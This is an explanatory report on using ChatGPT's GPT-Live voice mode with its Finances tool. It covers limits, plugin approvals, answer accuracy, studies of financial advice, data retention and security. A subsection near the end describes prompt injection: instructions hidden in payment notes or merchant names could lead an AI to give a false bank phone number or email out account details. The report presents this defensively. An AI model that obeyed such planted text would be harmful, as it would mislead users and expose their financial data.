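Since then, voice conversations have ended when Plus and Pro users reach their limit, instead of switching to a smaller speech model, though users can continue in text. Because the allowance doesn't reset at midnight, a Plus user who uses all three hours between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m. will have to wait until the following evening to talk again. The background models have separate limits that depend on the plan, so someone who uses the strongest one heavily could reach its limit before running out of talk time.

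### Plugins and on-screen approval

At launch, GPT-Live could not use connected apps or plugins (Thurrott, 2026). It could discuss how to keep a budget but couldn't open a user's calendar or email. The September update added connected apps and plugins, including for Free and Go users where their plan supports them.

Plugins keep their usual permissions in a voice conversation. The default setting, "Allow low-risk actions", lets ChatGPT consult connected data when relevant without asking every time. Adding up last month's restaurant bills seems to count as low-risk, but OpenAI hasn't said how the setting applies to Finances.

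Sensitive actions need approval on the screen. If the user asks ChatGPT to email a summary of their spending to their partner, for instance, Voice may show a request that the user has to accept with a tap or click, and saying "yes" has no effect. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, but it prevents a voice on the television from approving an email and lets the user see the recipient's name before the email goes out. 新智元 welcomed the rule because ChatGPT could mishear a name and send an email to the wrong person.

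The rule also limits what people can do without looking at their phone. For example, a driver who asks for something that needs approval would have to wait until they can safely use the screen. This should rarely affect questions to Finances, because the tool only reads data.

The boundary becomes less clear when a user combines Finances with other plugins. OpenAI's promotional video for the September update, which 新智元 describes, shows ChatGPT finding that a magazine has charged someone twice, cancelling the duplicate subscription and writing an email requesting a refund. Finances could help by finding the two charges in the card records, but the cancellation and the email would need other tools, with their own permissions and approvals.

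For developers, OpenAI also keeps permissions outside the speech model, GPT-Live, which runs the conversation. A background model or service does the work, and the app controls permissions and confirmations. The app can therefore still block an action if GPT-Live misunderstands a sentence. This separation doesn't protect against a wrong total, because ChatGPT can say one without anyone's approval.

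### Complaints and changes since the launch

OpenAI had reason to be careful about replacing its older voices. In August 2025 it announced that it would retire Standard after 30 days, but it kept the mode after users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* (2025) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that the mode was "special to many". OpenAI also promised to address users' feedback in Advanced. More than a year later, it is retiring both Standard and Advanced and moving everyone to Live.

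The lack of plugins was one of the clearer frustrations with the first version of GPT-Live. 新智元 joked that Voice could chat for an hour but couldn't help with a question about tomorrow's meeting, and quoted a user who had wanted plugins a month earlier. OpenAI added plugins 11 weeks after launch. It had already started letting users upload files during voice conversations on 7 August, so someone could have discussed a bank statement aloud without linking the account.

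OpenAI warned at launch that GPT-Live might have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. GPT-Live-1.1 improved the accents, and OpenAI added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. The same update included new search phrases, perhaps because the old ones had become repetitive, though OpenAI didn't describe the change as a response to complaints.

Since August, ChatGPT on phones has been able to check whether the user is still there when a background conversation seems to have gone quiet, and end the session if nobody replies. This can save talk time and makes it less likely that the microphone stays on after someone has finished discussing their money. In the same update, OpenAI shortened connection times on Android.

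During development, OpenAI sent a small but growing share of real voice sessions to both Advanced and GPT-Live. Users heard only Advanced, while engineers monitored GPT-Live. According to Uberti and Malkani, this exposed problems that short tests had missed, including memory pressure in long sessions and errors when people disconnected. The trial could show whether the system kept up with real traffic, but not how people would react to GPT-Live's replies, since nobody heard them.

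Unwanted interruptions remain the main known fault in the conversation itself. On 30 November, OpenAI's help page still had a troubleshooting entry for when ChatGPT interrupts users or replies stop partway. Noise, long pauses and other voices are the usual causes. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens.

### One question, from sound to spoken figure

In an invented example, it is 18 November and a user has linked the credit card they use for all their meals. In October, the card had 14 restaurant and café purchases totalling $486. Nine of them, totalling $312, were ordinary meals near home. The other five came from a work trip to Denver between 13 and 15 October. They were a $14 breakfast at the user's home airport and four purchases in Denver totalling $160.

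The user asks, "How much did I spend on eating out last month?" ChatGPT begins to answer, and the user interrupts with "No, leave out the work trip." The likely steps are as follows.

| Step | What happens | What OpenAI has documented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone streams the question to GPT-Live while the user is still talking. | Documented for ChatGPT Voice |
| 2 | The server builds a text message from partial transcripts. | Documented for ChatGPT Voice |
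| 3 | GPT-Live passes the question to a reasoning model and says that it is checking. | Documented for questions that need tools, inferred for Finances |
| 4 | The reasoning model takes "last month" to mean October. | Use of the device's time zone documented for words like "today", inferred here |
| 5 | It retrieves the October transactions, selects those categorized as dining and adds them up to $486. | Inferred |
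| 6 | GPT-Live says that the total is $486 and starts to describe the largest purchase. | Speaking the result documented, wording invented |
| 7 | The user says "No, leave out the work trip," and GPT-Live stops. | Documented for ChatGPT Voice |
| 8 | GPT-Live passes on the correction, along with the earlier question. | Handover documented, inferred for Finances |
| 9 | The reasoning model identifies five purchases from the trip and subtracts $174. | Inferred |
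| 10 | GPT-Live says that the new total is $312, and the words appear in the chat. | Speech and text documented, figure invented |

Most of the uncertainty is in steps 5 and 9, where ChatGPT uses the financial data. To apply the correction, it has to work out which purchases belong to the work trip, because no transaction comes with a "work trip" label. It could look for purchases in another city, use the dates of a flight or hotel booking, use something the user has told it before, or ask the user.

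These methods can give different totals. If ChatGPT removes only the purchases in Denver, it leaves in the airport breakfast and says $326. If it removes every restaurant purchase from 13 to 15 October, it gets the right total, $312, but only because the user bought no other meals near home on those dates. If they had picked up a $40 family dinner on the way back from the airport on the 15th, the date method would have removed that too. The user couldn't tell which method ChatGPT used unless it said so.

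The timing of the interruption also matters. In the table, the user corrects the question after hearing $486. If they spoke sooner, while the reasoning model was still adding up the transactions, GPT-Live would have a request in progress that no longer matched what the user wanted. It could cancel that request, or let it finish and then subtract the trip. If it instead spoke the unadjusted result, the user would hear "$486" just after asking ChatGPT to leave out the trip and would take it as the corrected total.

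OpenAI's sample code for developers attaches an identifier to each delegated task so that an app can match a result to the request that produced it. ChatGPT may use the same method, but OpenAI hasn't said so. As a simple safeguard, ChatGPT could say what its answer covers, as in "$312 in October, without the five purchases from 13 to 15 October". The user could then catch an outdated result or a meal that ChatGPT had wrongly counted as part of the trip.

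## How accurate the answers are

OpenAI has published one overall score for ChatGPT's answers to personal finance questions. The score is from May 2026, before Finances had voice conversations, and OpenAI has introduced several newer models since. Independent researchers have also tested chatbots on money questions, but nearly always without linked accounts, so their results are better evidence of ChatGPT's financial knowledge than of its ability to add up a month of card purchases.

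### OpenAI's benchmark

More than 50 finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate Finances by grading ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. OpenAI combined their grades for response quality with a measure of accuracy into a score out of 100. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the reasoning model that Finances used by default, scored 79. GPT-5.5 Pro, available to Pro subscribers, scored 82.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* reports that an older model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 59.4.

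A score of 79 combines accuracy and quality, so it isn't the percentage of answers that were right. OpenAI didn't give the weights, so there is no way to separate the two. If they counted equally, a model with 68 for accuracy and 90 for quality would score 79, and so would one with 90 for accuracy and 68 for quality. Someone who wants to know what they owe would much prefer the second model.

The score also doesn't distinguish small errors, such as a grocery total that is $5 off, from large ones, such as a missed $5,000 debt. OpenAI hasn't published the tasks, so it's unclear how many required ChatGPT to work through bank records. The company didn't mention any spoken questions.

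The gap of almost 20 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking matters for voice because users who leave ChatGPT on Instant may get a quick answer to a hard spoken question. But GPT-5.3 was also from an older generation, so the lack of reasoning time may explain only part of the gap.

It's unclear which model Finances uses now. OpenAI has since moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 models, with a different one for Free and Go users. It didn't say whether Finances moved too, and its help page for the tool doesn't list a model. If Finances did move, its accuracy may now depend on the user's plan. The GPT-6 models are probably better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finance score for any of them, so any estimate of how much better would be a guess.

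### The savings plan in OpenAI's launch post

Readers can check the sample savings plan in the launch post because it lists the user's spending from 1 February to 9 May next to the limits ChatGPT proposed. The user spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks over those 98 days, or roughly $503 a month. ChatGPT suggested a cap of $450 and counted a saving of $200 a month, but cutting spending from $503 to $450 saves only $53.

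The table shows the same calculation for the other categories. ChatGPT's grocery target was $125 to $150 a week, or $542 to $650 a month. ChatGPT set no limit for subscriptions, so the table uses its estimate of $30.

| Category | Spending in 98 days | Monthly average | Proposed monthly limit | Saving at that limit | Saving in ChatGPT's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
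| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $667 | $542–$650 | $17–$126 | $125 |
| Subscriptions and bills | $420 | $130 | None | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $6,890 | $2,138 | | About $240–$345 | $705 |

ChatGPT added its five savings correctly, but three of them are far larger than the spending limits it set would produce. The grocery saving is right only if the user always spends the lowest amount in the range. A saving of $705 would be about a third of the user's spending in the five categories, which is a lot for someone who asked to save "a little bit more".

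The total would still be wrong if the months were counted differently. If all the spending fell in February, March and April, with none in the first nine days of May, the monthly averages would be higher, but the limits would still save only $387 to $495.

ChatGPT may have compared its limits with a recent expensive month that the post doesn't show. To save $200 with a $450 dining cap, the user would have to be spending $650 a month. If they spent that much in April, they spent $970 over the other 68 days, or about $434 a month, so the cap would save nothing in a typical month. Shopping fits this explanation too, since ChatGPT warned that it could grow to "$500–$700 months", and a $300 cap would save $200 in a $500 month.

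The mistake could cause trouble because ChatGPT also advised moving $500 a month into savings automatically. At the average rate of spending, the limits would free up $155 to $260 a month less than that, a shortfall of $465 to $780 over June, July and August. On a salary of $110,000, the user might have the money anyway, but the plan doesn't show where it would come from.

One example can't show how often Finances makes this kind of mistake, and OpenAI doesn't say which model wrote the plan or whether staff edited it. Still, OpenAI picked this answer to advertise the tool. Missing transactions and wrong categories can't explain the mistake, since the plan's savings don't follow from ChatGPT's own spending figures. Graders could reasonably give such an answer good marks for tone and organization, which is one reason a combined score for quality and accuracy is hard to interpret.

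### Independent tests of financial answers

Which?, a British consumer organization, asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 common questions about subjects such as pensions, debt, tax and mortgages. Its researchers marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria, including accuracy. ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest for accuracy, at 58%, and Google's Gemini scored highest, at 67%. The markers could give partial credit, so 58% is an average mark of 11.6 out of 20, not the share of answers that were correct.

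The tools did best on questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as tips for paying off debt. ChatGPT sensibly asked about salary and deposit before estimating how large a mortgage someone could get. But when Which? asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT described a product that didn't exist, and it referred someone looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed.

Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. That is a fair objection to the ranking, since one question is worth up to 6.7 percentage points and ChatGPT was only nine points behind Gemini. OpenAI replied that its own testing with web search turned on had given different results. Several tools had also given British users American information, but that fault matters less for Finances, which is available only in the United States.

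The invented savings product is more worrying, because OpenAI suggests using Finances to think about moving idle cash into an account with a higher yield. ChatGPT can read the user's current balance from their bank, but it has to find today's rates elsewhere, so it could get the balance right and still recommend an account that doesn't exist.

Tax is another weak area. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) measures accuracy on separate personal finance topics. On personal income tax planning, six closed models, whose underlying files aren't public, scored between 40% and 100%, while open models, which anyone can download, scored 10% to 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were often close to perfect on core topics such as diversifying a portfolio or deciding whether to buy or rent a home. A model with a good average score can therefore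 still do poorly on one subject. OpenAI says Finances can point out possible deductions and estimated tax payments to review, but tells users that it doesn't replace a tax professional.

Older results look worse, but they are of limited use now. *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice*, by Al-Sibai, reports that three researchers asked GPT-4o and three rival models 12 finance questions and got strikingly bad answers. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, although voice users were still getting answers from a model of that era until July 2026.

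#### When there is no single right answer

Many of the questions people ask in Finances call for judgment, such as "How much cash should I keep in checking?" On such questions, a chatbot can give defensible advice that another chatbot would contradict.

*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports that University of Georgia researchers described three fictional people to ChatGPT and six other chatbots. They asked how large an emergency fund should be, how to invest $300,000 with a low tolerance for risk, and how much a retiree should withdraw from savings. All seven chatbots recommended the standard 4% withdrawal rate, but they disagreed about the emergency fund. Claude suggested $37,500, about $10,000 more than the average of the others.

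The researchers also changed the fictional person's race and gender and kept everything else the same. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the researchers, suggested the recommendations may reflect an assumption that members of some groups take longer to find a new job. The researchers judged the advice sound overall, but a person who follows it may keep thousands of dollars in cash because of an assumption they aren't told about.

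This could matter more in voice conversations. The study's prompts stated the person's race and gender, but GPT-Live receives the user's voice, which can suggest gender, age or where someone grew up even if the user never mentions them. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of this information reaches the reasoning model or affects financial answers.

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented investor profiles and had each model choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for every profile. The paper's subtitle, "Same Client, Different Advice", suggests that their choices differed. GPT-5.5 was the model behind Finances at launch, so the portfolio it chooses may not be the only reasonable one.

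In another study, researchers had 1,000 adults write prompts asking an AI model for financial advice, then simulated the lifetime effects of following the answers. Taha Choukhmane of MIT, a co-author, told Michigan Public in *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) that the model "gets a lot of things right". It tended to encourage people to save more, put more into the stock market and take less risk as they got older.

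The wording of the question affected the advice. MIT Sloan (2026), summarizing what appears to be the same study, reported that prompts by people with more financial knowledge or experience with AI led to higher simulated wealth. Prompts by men also led to higher simulated wealth than prompts by women, partly because they tended to produce more aggressive investment advice. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports the same pattern. Advice that leads to higher simulated wealth isn't always better, though. A portfolio with more stocks will usually grow more in a simulation, but it may be wrong for someone who needs the money in two years.

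Speaking could make this problem worse or better. People who talk before they have worked out what to ask may leave out the interest rate on a loan or the date they need the money. But they can also add details as they go. Finances can look up balances and debts, which a chatbot without account access can't do, although it can't supply a goal the user has never mentioned.

Human planners also pay attention to things that account data doesn't show. Taylor (2026) compared chatbots with certified financial planners for Kiplinger magazine in *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*. According to CFP Board's summary, the chatbots often gave sound guidance but frequently fell short on personal circumstances and emotions. CFP Board certifies planners, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the other evidence fairly well.

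NerdWallet commissioned a Harris Poll survey of more than 2,000 Americans, 496 of whom had asked a chatbot about personal finance. Among people who had experience with chatbot advice, 39% said it had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. Few of them can know how their finances would have fared without it, and the figures cover chatbots in general.

### Hands-on reviews of Finances

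Detailed reviews of Finances itself are scarce. In TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature* (summer 2026), the writer linked some accounts and typed questions about eating out, subscriptions and changes in monthly spending. ChatGPT broke down the restaurant spending and pointed out a recent rise, which the writer attributed to warmer weather. The writer also recognized several spikes as birthdays and family celebrations. ChatGPT put the recurring charges in one list, which the writer called one of the most practical moments of the test.

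When ChatGPT flagged some large purchases at unfamiliar places, the writer explained that they were gifts. ChatGPT then attributed much of the month's increase in spending to them and described everyday spending as fairly steady. Conversation was useful here because the card records alone couldn't have shown what the purchases were for.

The review suggests that the tool is convenient, but it is weak evidence that the answers are accurate. The writer doesn't report comparing any total with a bank statement. Recognizing a birthday dinner shows that ChatGPT found some of the right transactions, but it wouldn't reveal a restaurant or subscription that ChatGPT had left out. The writer also tested the tool in text, before voice was available.

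OpenAI's launch post quotes a Pro user who says Finances helped him make a realistic plan for paying off his mortgage. The quote, which OpenAI selected, gives no figures to check.

In a more useful review, the tester would add up a month of transactions by hand, then ask ChatGPT 50 questions with known answers, once by typing and once aloud, using the same account and model settings. This would show how often ChatGPT was wrong, how large the errors were and whether asking aloud made any difference.

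### What speech adds

A voice conversation can go wrong in all the ways a typed one can. ChatGPT may also mishear the user, GPT-Live may change a figure when it speaks the result, and the user may mishear or forget the answer.

Voice conversations add two chances for error, because ChatGPT can mishear a question or misstate a total. In a hypothetical example, it finds the right total for 95% of typed questions, hears 98% of spoken questions correctly, and says 99% of its totals correctly. If these errors are independent, about 92% of spoken answers will be right (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99). OpenAI hasn't published the real rates for Finances, so the actual gap between speech and text could be larger or too small to notice.

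#### Misheard amounts, names and dates

A question like "How much did I spend on groceries last month?" is fairly safe because it contains no amount for ChatGPT to mishear, and the figures in the answer come from the bank. Errors are more likely when the user supplies a number. Suppose someone wants to save $1,800 for a trip and says they can put aside $50 a week, which would take 36 weeks. If ChatGPT hears $15, it will answer 120 weeks. Most people would notice that mistake, but they might not notice if they said $60 and ChatGPT heard $50.

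A misheard amount could also affect later conversations. If someone says they owe their parents $15,000 and ChatGPT saves $50,000 as a financial memory, it could use the wrong figure for months. Users can view and delete these memories on the Finances page, so they may want to check it after mentioning a large sum aloud.

If ChatGPT mishears "since the thirteenth" as "since the thirtieth", it would give a very different total. If it mishears the name of a small shop, it may find no transactions and report that the user spent nothing there. A regular customer would know that was wrong, but someone checking for a charge they didn't recognize might be falsely reassured.

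OpenAI hasn't published how often GPT-Live mishears amounts or names, but its updates to other features give some idea of when speech recognition is less accurate. According to Tech Dev Notes' *2026-06-26 Release Notes Summary* (2026), a new dictation model improved accuracy for accented, noisy, mixed-language, and quiet or whispered speech. People may well lower their voices to talk about money in public. When OpenAI introduced audio uploads in October, it warned that transcripts could contain errors and that performance could vary by language. Neither statement is about GPT-Live, but the same conditions probably make speech harder for it to recognize too.

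#### Reasoning about spoken questions

Speech could also lead to worse reasoning, even when ChatGPT recognizes every word. GPT-Live does far better on hard questions than the older Advanced mode because it passes them to a reasoning model. A comparison between GPT-Live and that same model answering the same financial questions in text would be more useful for Finances, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

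Spoken answers could be less accurate than typed ones because OpenAI may allow less reasoning in voice conversations, and because GPT-Live may do simple follow-up sums itself instead of passing them to the stronger model.

Another difference could come from GPT-6, which since October has been able to start a written answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings afterward. If Voice does something similar, a user might hear a provisional total and interrupt before ChatGPT has finished. OpenAI hasn't said whether Voice works this way.

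#### Holding several figures in mind

Users can't look back at a spoken number, so by the time ChatGPT gets to transportation, they may have forgotten the figure for dining and be unable to compare the two. The sample savings plan has up to three figures for each of five categories, and few people could check that many by ear.

ChatGPT can help by giving a shorter answer, but this may remove the evidence of a mistake. A user who hears only "You could save about $705 a month, starting with a $450 cap on dining" can't notice the problem with the plan. Someone reading the full version could divide the $1,620 dining total by a little over three months and see that spending was already close to the cap. A single spoken figure is fine for a balance or the date of the next bill, but a plan with many figures is much easier to judge on a screen.

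### Checking a spoken answer

A voice conversation also appears as text in the chat, so users don't have to rely on memory. Since August, content from the conversation can also appear on an iPhone's Lock Screen. This may let users see an answer without unlocking the phone, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of the reply fits there. Typed chats can include side-by-side comparisons and calculators, but it's unclear whether ChatGPT produces these during a voice conversation.

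The transcript is most useful for catching misheard words. If the user said $50 and the transcript shows $15, they know what went wrong and can correct it. But the transcript isn't verbatim, so it may not show exactly what either side said. Even a correct transcript doesn't show that the total is right.

Asking again takes only a few seconds, which is an advantage over many budgeting apps. But "Are you sure?" may lead the same model to repeat or change its answer without any new information. It's better to ask which accounts and dates ChatGPT used, or to have it list the three largest purchases in a total. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also cite the source data when it uses linked accounts, so the user can check the records behind a figure. For a decision involving a lot of money, the bank's statement is a better check than the Finances dashboard, which uses the same synced data and could repeat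 the same error.

Someone who had heard the sample savings plan could ask, "What do I spend on dining in an average month, and how far below that is the cap?" The answers should be about $503 and $53.

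## What happens to the recordings and the financial data

A spoken question about money can leave behind the bank data used to answer it, the text of the conversation, an audio recording and sometimes a financial memory. OpenAI has different rules for each, so disconnecting a bank account removes only some of these records.

| Data | Who holds it | How long | Use in training OpenAI's models | How to delete it |
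|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synced bank data | OpenAI and Plaid | Up to 30 days after disconnection, with exceptions at Plaid | Unclear for data that never appears in a chat | Disconnect Finances or remove the account |
| Credit report | OpenAI and Experian | At OpenAI, up to 30 days after disconnection | Unclear for data that never appears in a chat | Disconnect Experian |
| Chats and voice transcripts | OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Depends on the user's general setting | Delete the chat |
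| Voice recordings | OpenAI | 30 days | Only if the user chooses to share audio | Delete the chat or let the recording expire |
| Financial memories | OpenAI | No stated limit | No separate rule stated | Delete them on the Finances page |

If someone asks aloud about their medical bills on 1 December and disconnects their bank on 10 December, OpenAI should delete the recording by about 31 December and the bank data by 9 January. The transcript, including the total ChatGPT gave, stays in their chat history until they delete it.

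### Bank and credit data

Users can disconnect Finances under Apps in ChatGPT's settings, or remove a single account on the Finances page. OpenAI says that it and Plaid then delete the data within 30 days, although Plaid may keep some of it.

Plaid's *End User Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the exceptions. Plaid may keep data if the user has connected another app through it, still uses a Plaid service that needs the data, or has agreed to longer storage. It can also keep anonymized data and any data it needs for legal reasons, fraud prevention, support or investigations. The exception for other apps probably affects many people, since anyone who uses Plaid for a budgeting or payment app may still have data there after leaving Finances. US users can view and end these connections on the Plaid Portal website, where they can also delete the associated data.

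Plaid may also hold more data than the user shares with ChatGPT. Depending on the service, it can collect data from every account under the same bank login, including joint accounts. If a user links a joint account to Finances, ChatGPT may be able to answer questions about their partner's purchases, even if the partner doesn't know about the link.

Plaid's policy lets it use personal data to improve its services, develop new ones and infer details such as a person's likely annual income. Plaid also gives banks information based on their customers' connections to apps, which the banks can use to detect fraud or personalize their products. Plaid says it doesn't share personal information with outside companies for their marketing.

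Credit data has its own connection, so users who want to remove everything need to disconnect Experian as well as their banks. If they only turn off credit alerts, ChatGPT will still receive a new report every month. Disconnecting Experian doesn't affect the credit file it keeps for lenders.

### Chats and temporary chats

OpenAI keeps chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from view at once, and OpenAI erases it within 30 days unless the company has removed the identifying details or has a legal reason to keep it. The user can't get the chat back.

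Chats about money often repeat figures from the accounts. The savings plan in OpenAI's launch post, for example, gave the user's salary and their spending in five categories. All those figures would stay in the chat if the user disconnected their bank.

Since October, users have been able to lock a chat, which hides it from their ordinary history and search. They open it with a four-digit PIN or the device's security check, such as a fingerprint. This helps when other people use the same phone or computer, but OpenAI keeps a locked chat for as long as any other, and the training setting still applies.

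Temporary chats are more private but less useful for Finances. They don't appear in the chat history, and ChatGPT can't use linked accounts or financial memories in them. A user could still ask how a balance transfer works or type in figures for a calculation, but ChatGPT couldn't look up what they spent on groceries.

### Voice recordings

OpenAI stores audio from Live conversations with the transcript for 30 days. It used to keep these recordings for as long as the chat stayed in the user's history, so the current rule is an improvement for people who rarely delete chats.

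Deleting the chat may not remove the audio much sooner, because OpenAI can take up to 30 days for that deletion too. It can also keep recordings longer for security, safety or legal reasons.

The older Standard mode deletes audio right after transcribing it, unless the user has chosen to share recordings for training. Once OpenAI retires Standard, voice users will lose the option of immediate deletion.

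OpenAI also keeps dictated audio for as long as the chat remains in the user's history, according to its *Voice Dictation*. If someone dictates a question about their debts and keeps the chat for two years, OpenAI keeps the recording for two years. It would normally delete a Live recording of the same question after a month. Typing is the only one of these methods that creates no recording.

The microphone can also pick up people who never agreed to talk to ChatGPT. If a couple discusses a loan during a voice conversation, the recording may contain both voices, although only one of them has the account.

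### Financial memories

Financial memories can be as revealing as bank records because they contain what users say about their plans and relationships.

ChatGPT's memories remain after the user disconnects a bank or credit report, and OpenAI doesn't say how soon it erases deleted ones. Because ChatGPT stores memories separately from chats, someone who wants it to forget a debt would need to check both.

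### What OpenAI can use for training

The "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI may use ordinary chats and the transcripts of voice conversations to train its models. Users can turn it off under Data controls.

Audio needs a second permission, "Include your audio recordings". If users turn this on, OpenAI staff may listen to their recordings, for instance to find out where ChatGPT misheard something. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in a recording before training on it.

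Users can stop sharing new recordings at any time, but OpenAI may continue to use recordings that it has already separated from their accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes one use of shared audio, in which OpenAI tested the safety of its new speech models with recordings of real conversations. The company first checked that the users had given permission and had not since opted out, and took steps to remove identifying details. It then transcribed the recordings, had the models respond and assessed the responses.

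The rule for training models on bank data is less clear. OpenAI says that *conversations* with Finances follow the user's general training setting. That covers a chat in which ChatGPT says the user spent $486 on restaurants, but not directly the hundreds of synced transactions that may never appear in a chat. Turning the setting off is still sensible, though OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating a rule for the synced data.

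### If someone gets into the ChatGPT account

A thief who gets into a ChatGPT account can't use Finances to move money, but they could still learn a great deal from it. They could ask which bank holds the most savings instead of searching through statements.

When Finances launched, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, called its read-only design "meaningfully safer" than a tool that can move money but warned that "view-only does not mean low-risk" (The Record, *Experts warn of privacy risks*). Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, said that collecting so much financial data in one place makes the account a valuable target.

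The information could also help someone commit fraud later. A caller who knows that someone paid a particular hotel $612 last Tuesday could pose convincingly as their bank's fraud department.

The best defense is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from the user's phone. OpenAI recommended turning it on in the launch post but did not describe it as a condition of linking a bank. Given what the account can reveal, OpenAI has good reason to require it.

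Kelley also advised users to log out of other sessions, review their memory settings and delete chats and memories they no longer need. Since September, ChatGPT's security history has listed sign-ins and changes to security settings, with the time, approximate location and device. Users can spot an intruder this way, but only after the intruder has had access to the account.

### Being overheard

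People nearby may hear both the question and the answer in a voice conversation. Asking "How much do I still owe on my credit card?" suggests that the user has credit card debt, even if nobody hears the amount.

Headphones keep ChatGPT's answer private, but people nearby can still hear a spoken question. Typing the question may not keep the answer private, because ChatGPT can speak its reply to a typed message while a voice conversation is active. Someone on a train who types a question about their salary could therefore hear the answer from the phone's speaker. Ending the voice conversation before typing keeps both the question and the answer private.

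Passengers in a car can also hear a conversation through CarPlay. Drivers can set ChatGPT to start listening automatically in CarPlay, so they may want to check that setting before giving anyone a lift.

### If another person speaks to ChatGPT

OpenAI's documents on ChatGPT Voice don't describe any check on who is speaking, so it is safer to assume that anyone who can speak to an open conversation can ask about the linked accounts. A friend who picks up an unlocked phone could ask for a savings account balance, and ChatGPT might give it.

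OpenAI had testers examine "speaker identification" and impersonation before it released GPT-Live. The system card lists these among the safety risks, alongside scams and self-harm. The testers were probably checking whether the model would identify people from their voices or imitate them, which is different from verifying that a speaker is the account holder.

A voice conversation can continue in the background while the phone is locked, so if someone leaves their phone on a desk without ending the conversation, a colleague might be able to pick it up. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT will answer questions about linked accounts while the phone is locked. Users can avoid the risk by ending the conversation when they finish or turning off background conversations in the Voice settings.

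Another person would mostly harm the user's privacy, because they couldn't approve a sensitive action by voice. But they might be able to add false information. If a visitor jokes that the user is saving for a yacht, ChatGPT could conceivably store that as a financial memory and use it in later planning.

A voice check would have drawbacks too. Software can imitate voices, and a user's voice may change with a cold. OpenAI would also need to store a voiceprint, which is itself sensitive data. Asking for a PIN or fingerprint before ChatGPT reads out a balance would be simpler, though it would slow down hands-free use.

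### Instructions hidden in account data

Some of the text in a person's bank records comes from strangers. Businesses choose their own names, and people who send money can often attach a note. If that text reaches ChatGPT, the model reads it along with the user's question.

This creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read. A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, so it can treat data as instructions. In principle, a stranger could send someone a dollar with a note containing instructions for ChatGPT.

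The read-only design limits the harm. If ChatGPT followed such a note while using only Finances, it couldn't make a payment, but it could give a misleading answer, such as telling the user to call a false number for their bank. The risk grows if the user has connected plugins that can send messages, because ChatGPT might follow a hidden instruction to email out account details. On-screen approval helps if the user reads the recipient and the message before accepting.

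The problem is harder to spot in speech because users hear only a summary, not the strange note they might have noticed in a list of transactions. Users have reason to be suspicious if an answer about their spending suddenly includes a phone number, a link or an urgent request to move money. They can check with the bank using the number on their card.

Developers can reduce the risk by training models to ignore instructions in data, filtering suspicious text and limiting what a model can do after reading it. Users can help by disconnecting plugins they don't need.

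### Privacy objections and OpenAI's answers

Ridhi Shetty, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that the limits on what ChatGPT can read don't go far enough. She told The Record that even without full account numbers, financial data can reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships. For example, regular payments to a clinic or a divorce lawyer may reveal more about someone than their account number would.

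The Record doesn't quote a response from OpenAI. In its launch post, OpenAI said that users stay in control because they can disconnect accounts, delete chats and memories, and choose whether their conversations train its models. These controls are useful for removing data or restricting some uses of it, but they don't really address Shetty's concern about how much ChatGPT can learn while the accounts are linked.

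Shetty also pointed out that the launch announcement didn't rule out using financial data for advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". OpenAI has said that advertisers don't see users' chats or memories and receive only overall figures on how their ads perform. That leaves open whether OpenAI itself could use someone's finances to choose which ads to show them.

OpenAI's launch post covered deletion, temporary chats and training, but not advertising. IBTimes UK therefore overstated its criticism when it wrote, in the full headline of *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts*, that the company "Keeps Mum on Data Use".

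In its coverage of the launch, Tom's Guide mentioned a class action lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had shared ChatGPT data with Google and Meta. The allegation was about ChatGPT in general, not Finances.

### How many people would link their accounts

In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in the UK, 70% said they would not let an AI have real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 13% said they would. Among people who had used AI, 63% were unwilling and 18% were willing. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, commissioned the survey, titled *AI Consumer Research*.

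Among respondents, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, but only 15% trusted them to handle personal information responsibly.

Fewer people had actually given an AI tool this kind of access. Of those who used AI for tasks such as budgeting or managing savings, 14% had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, or about 2% of everyone surveyed. More of these users (24%) had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

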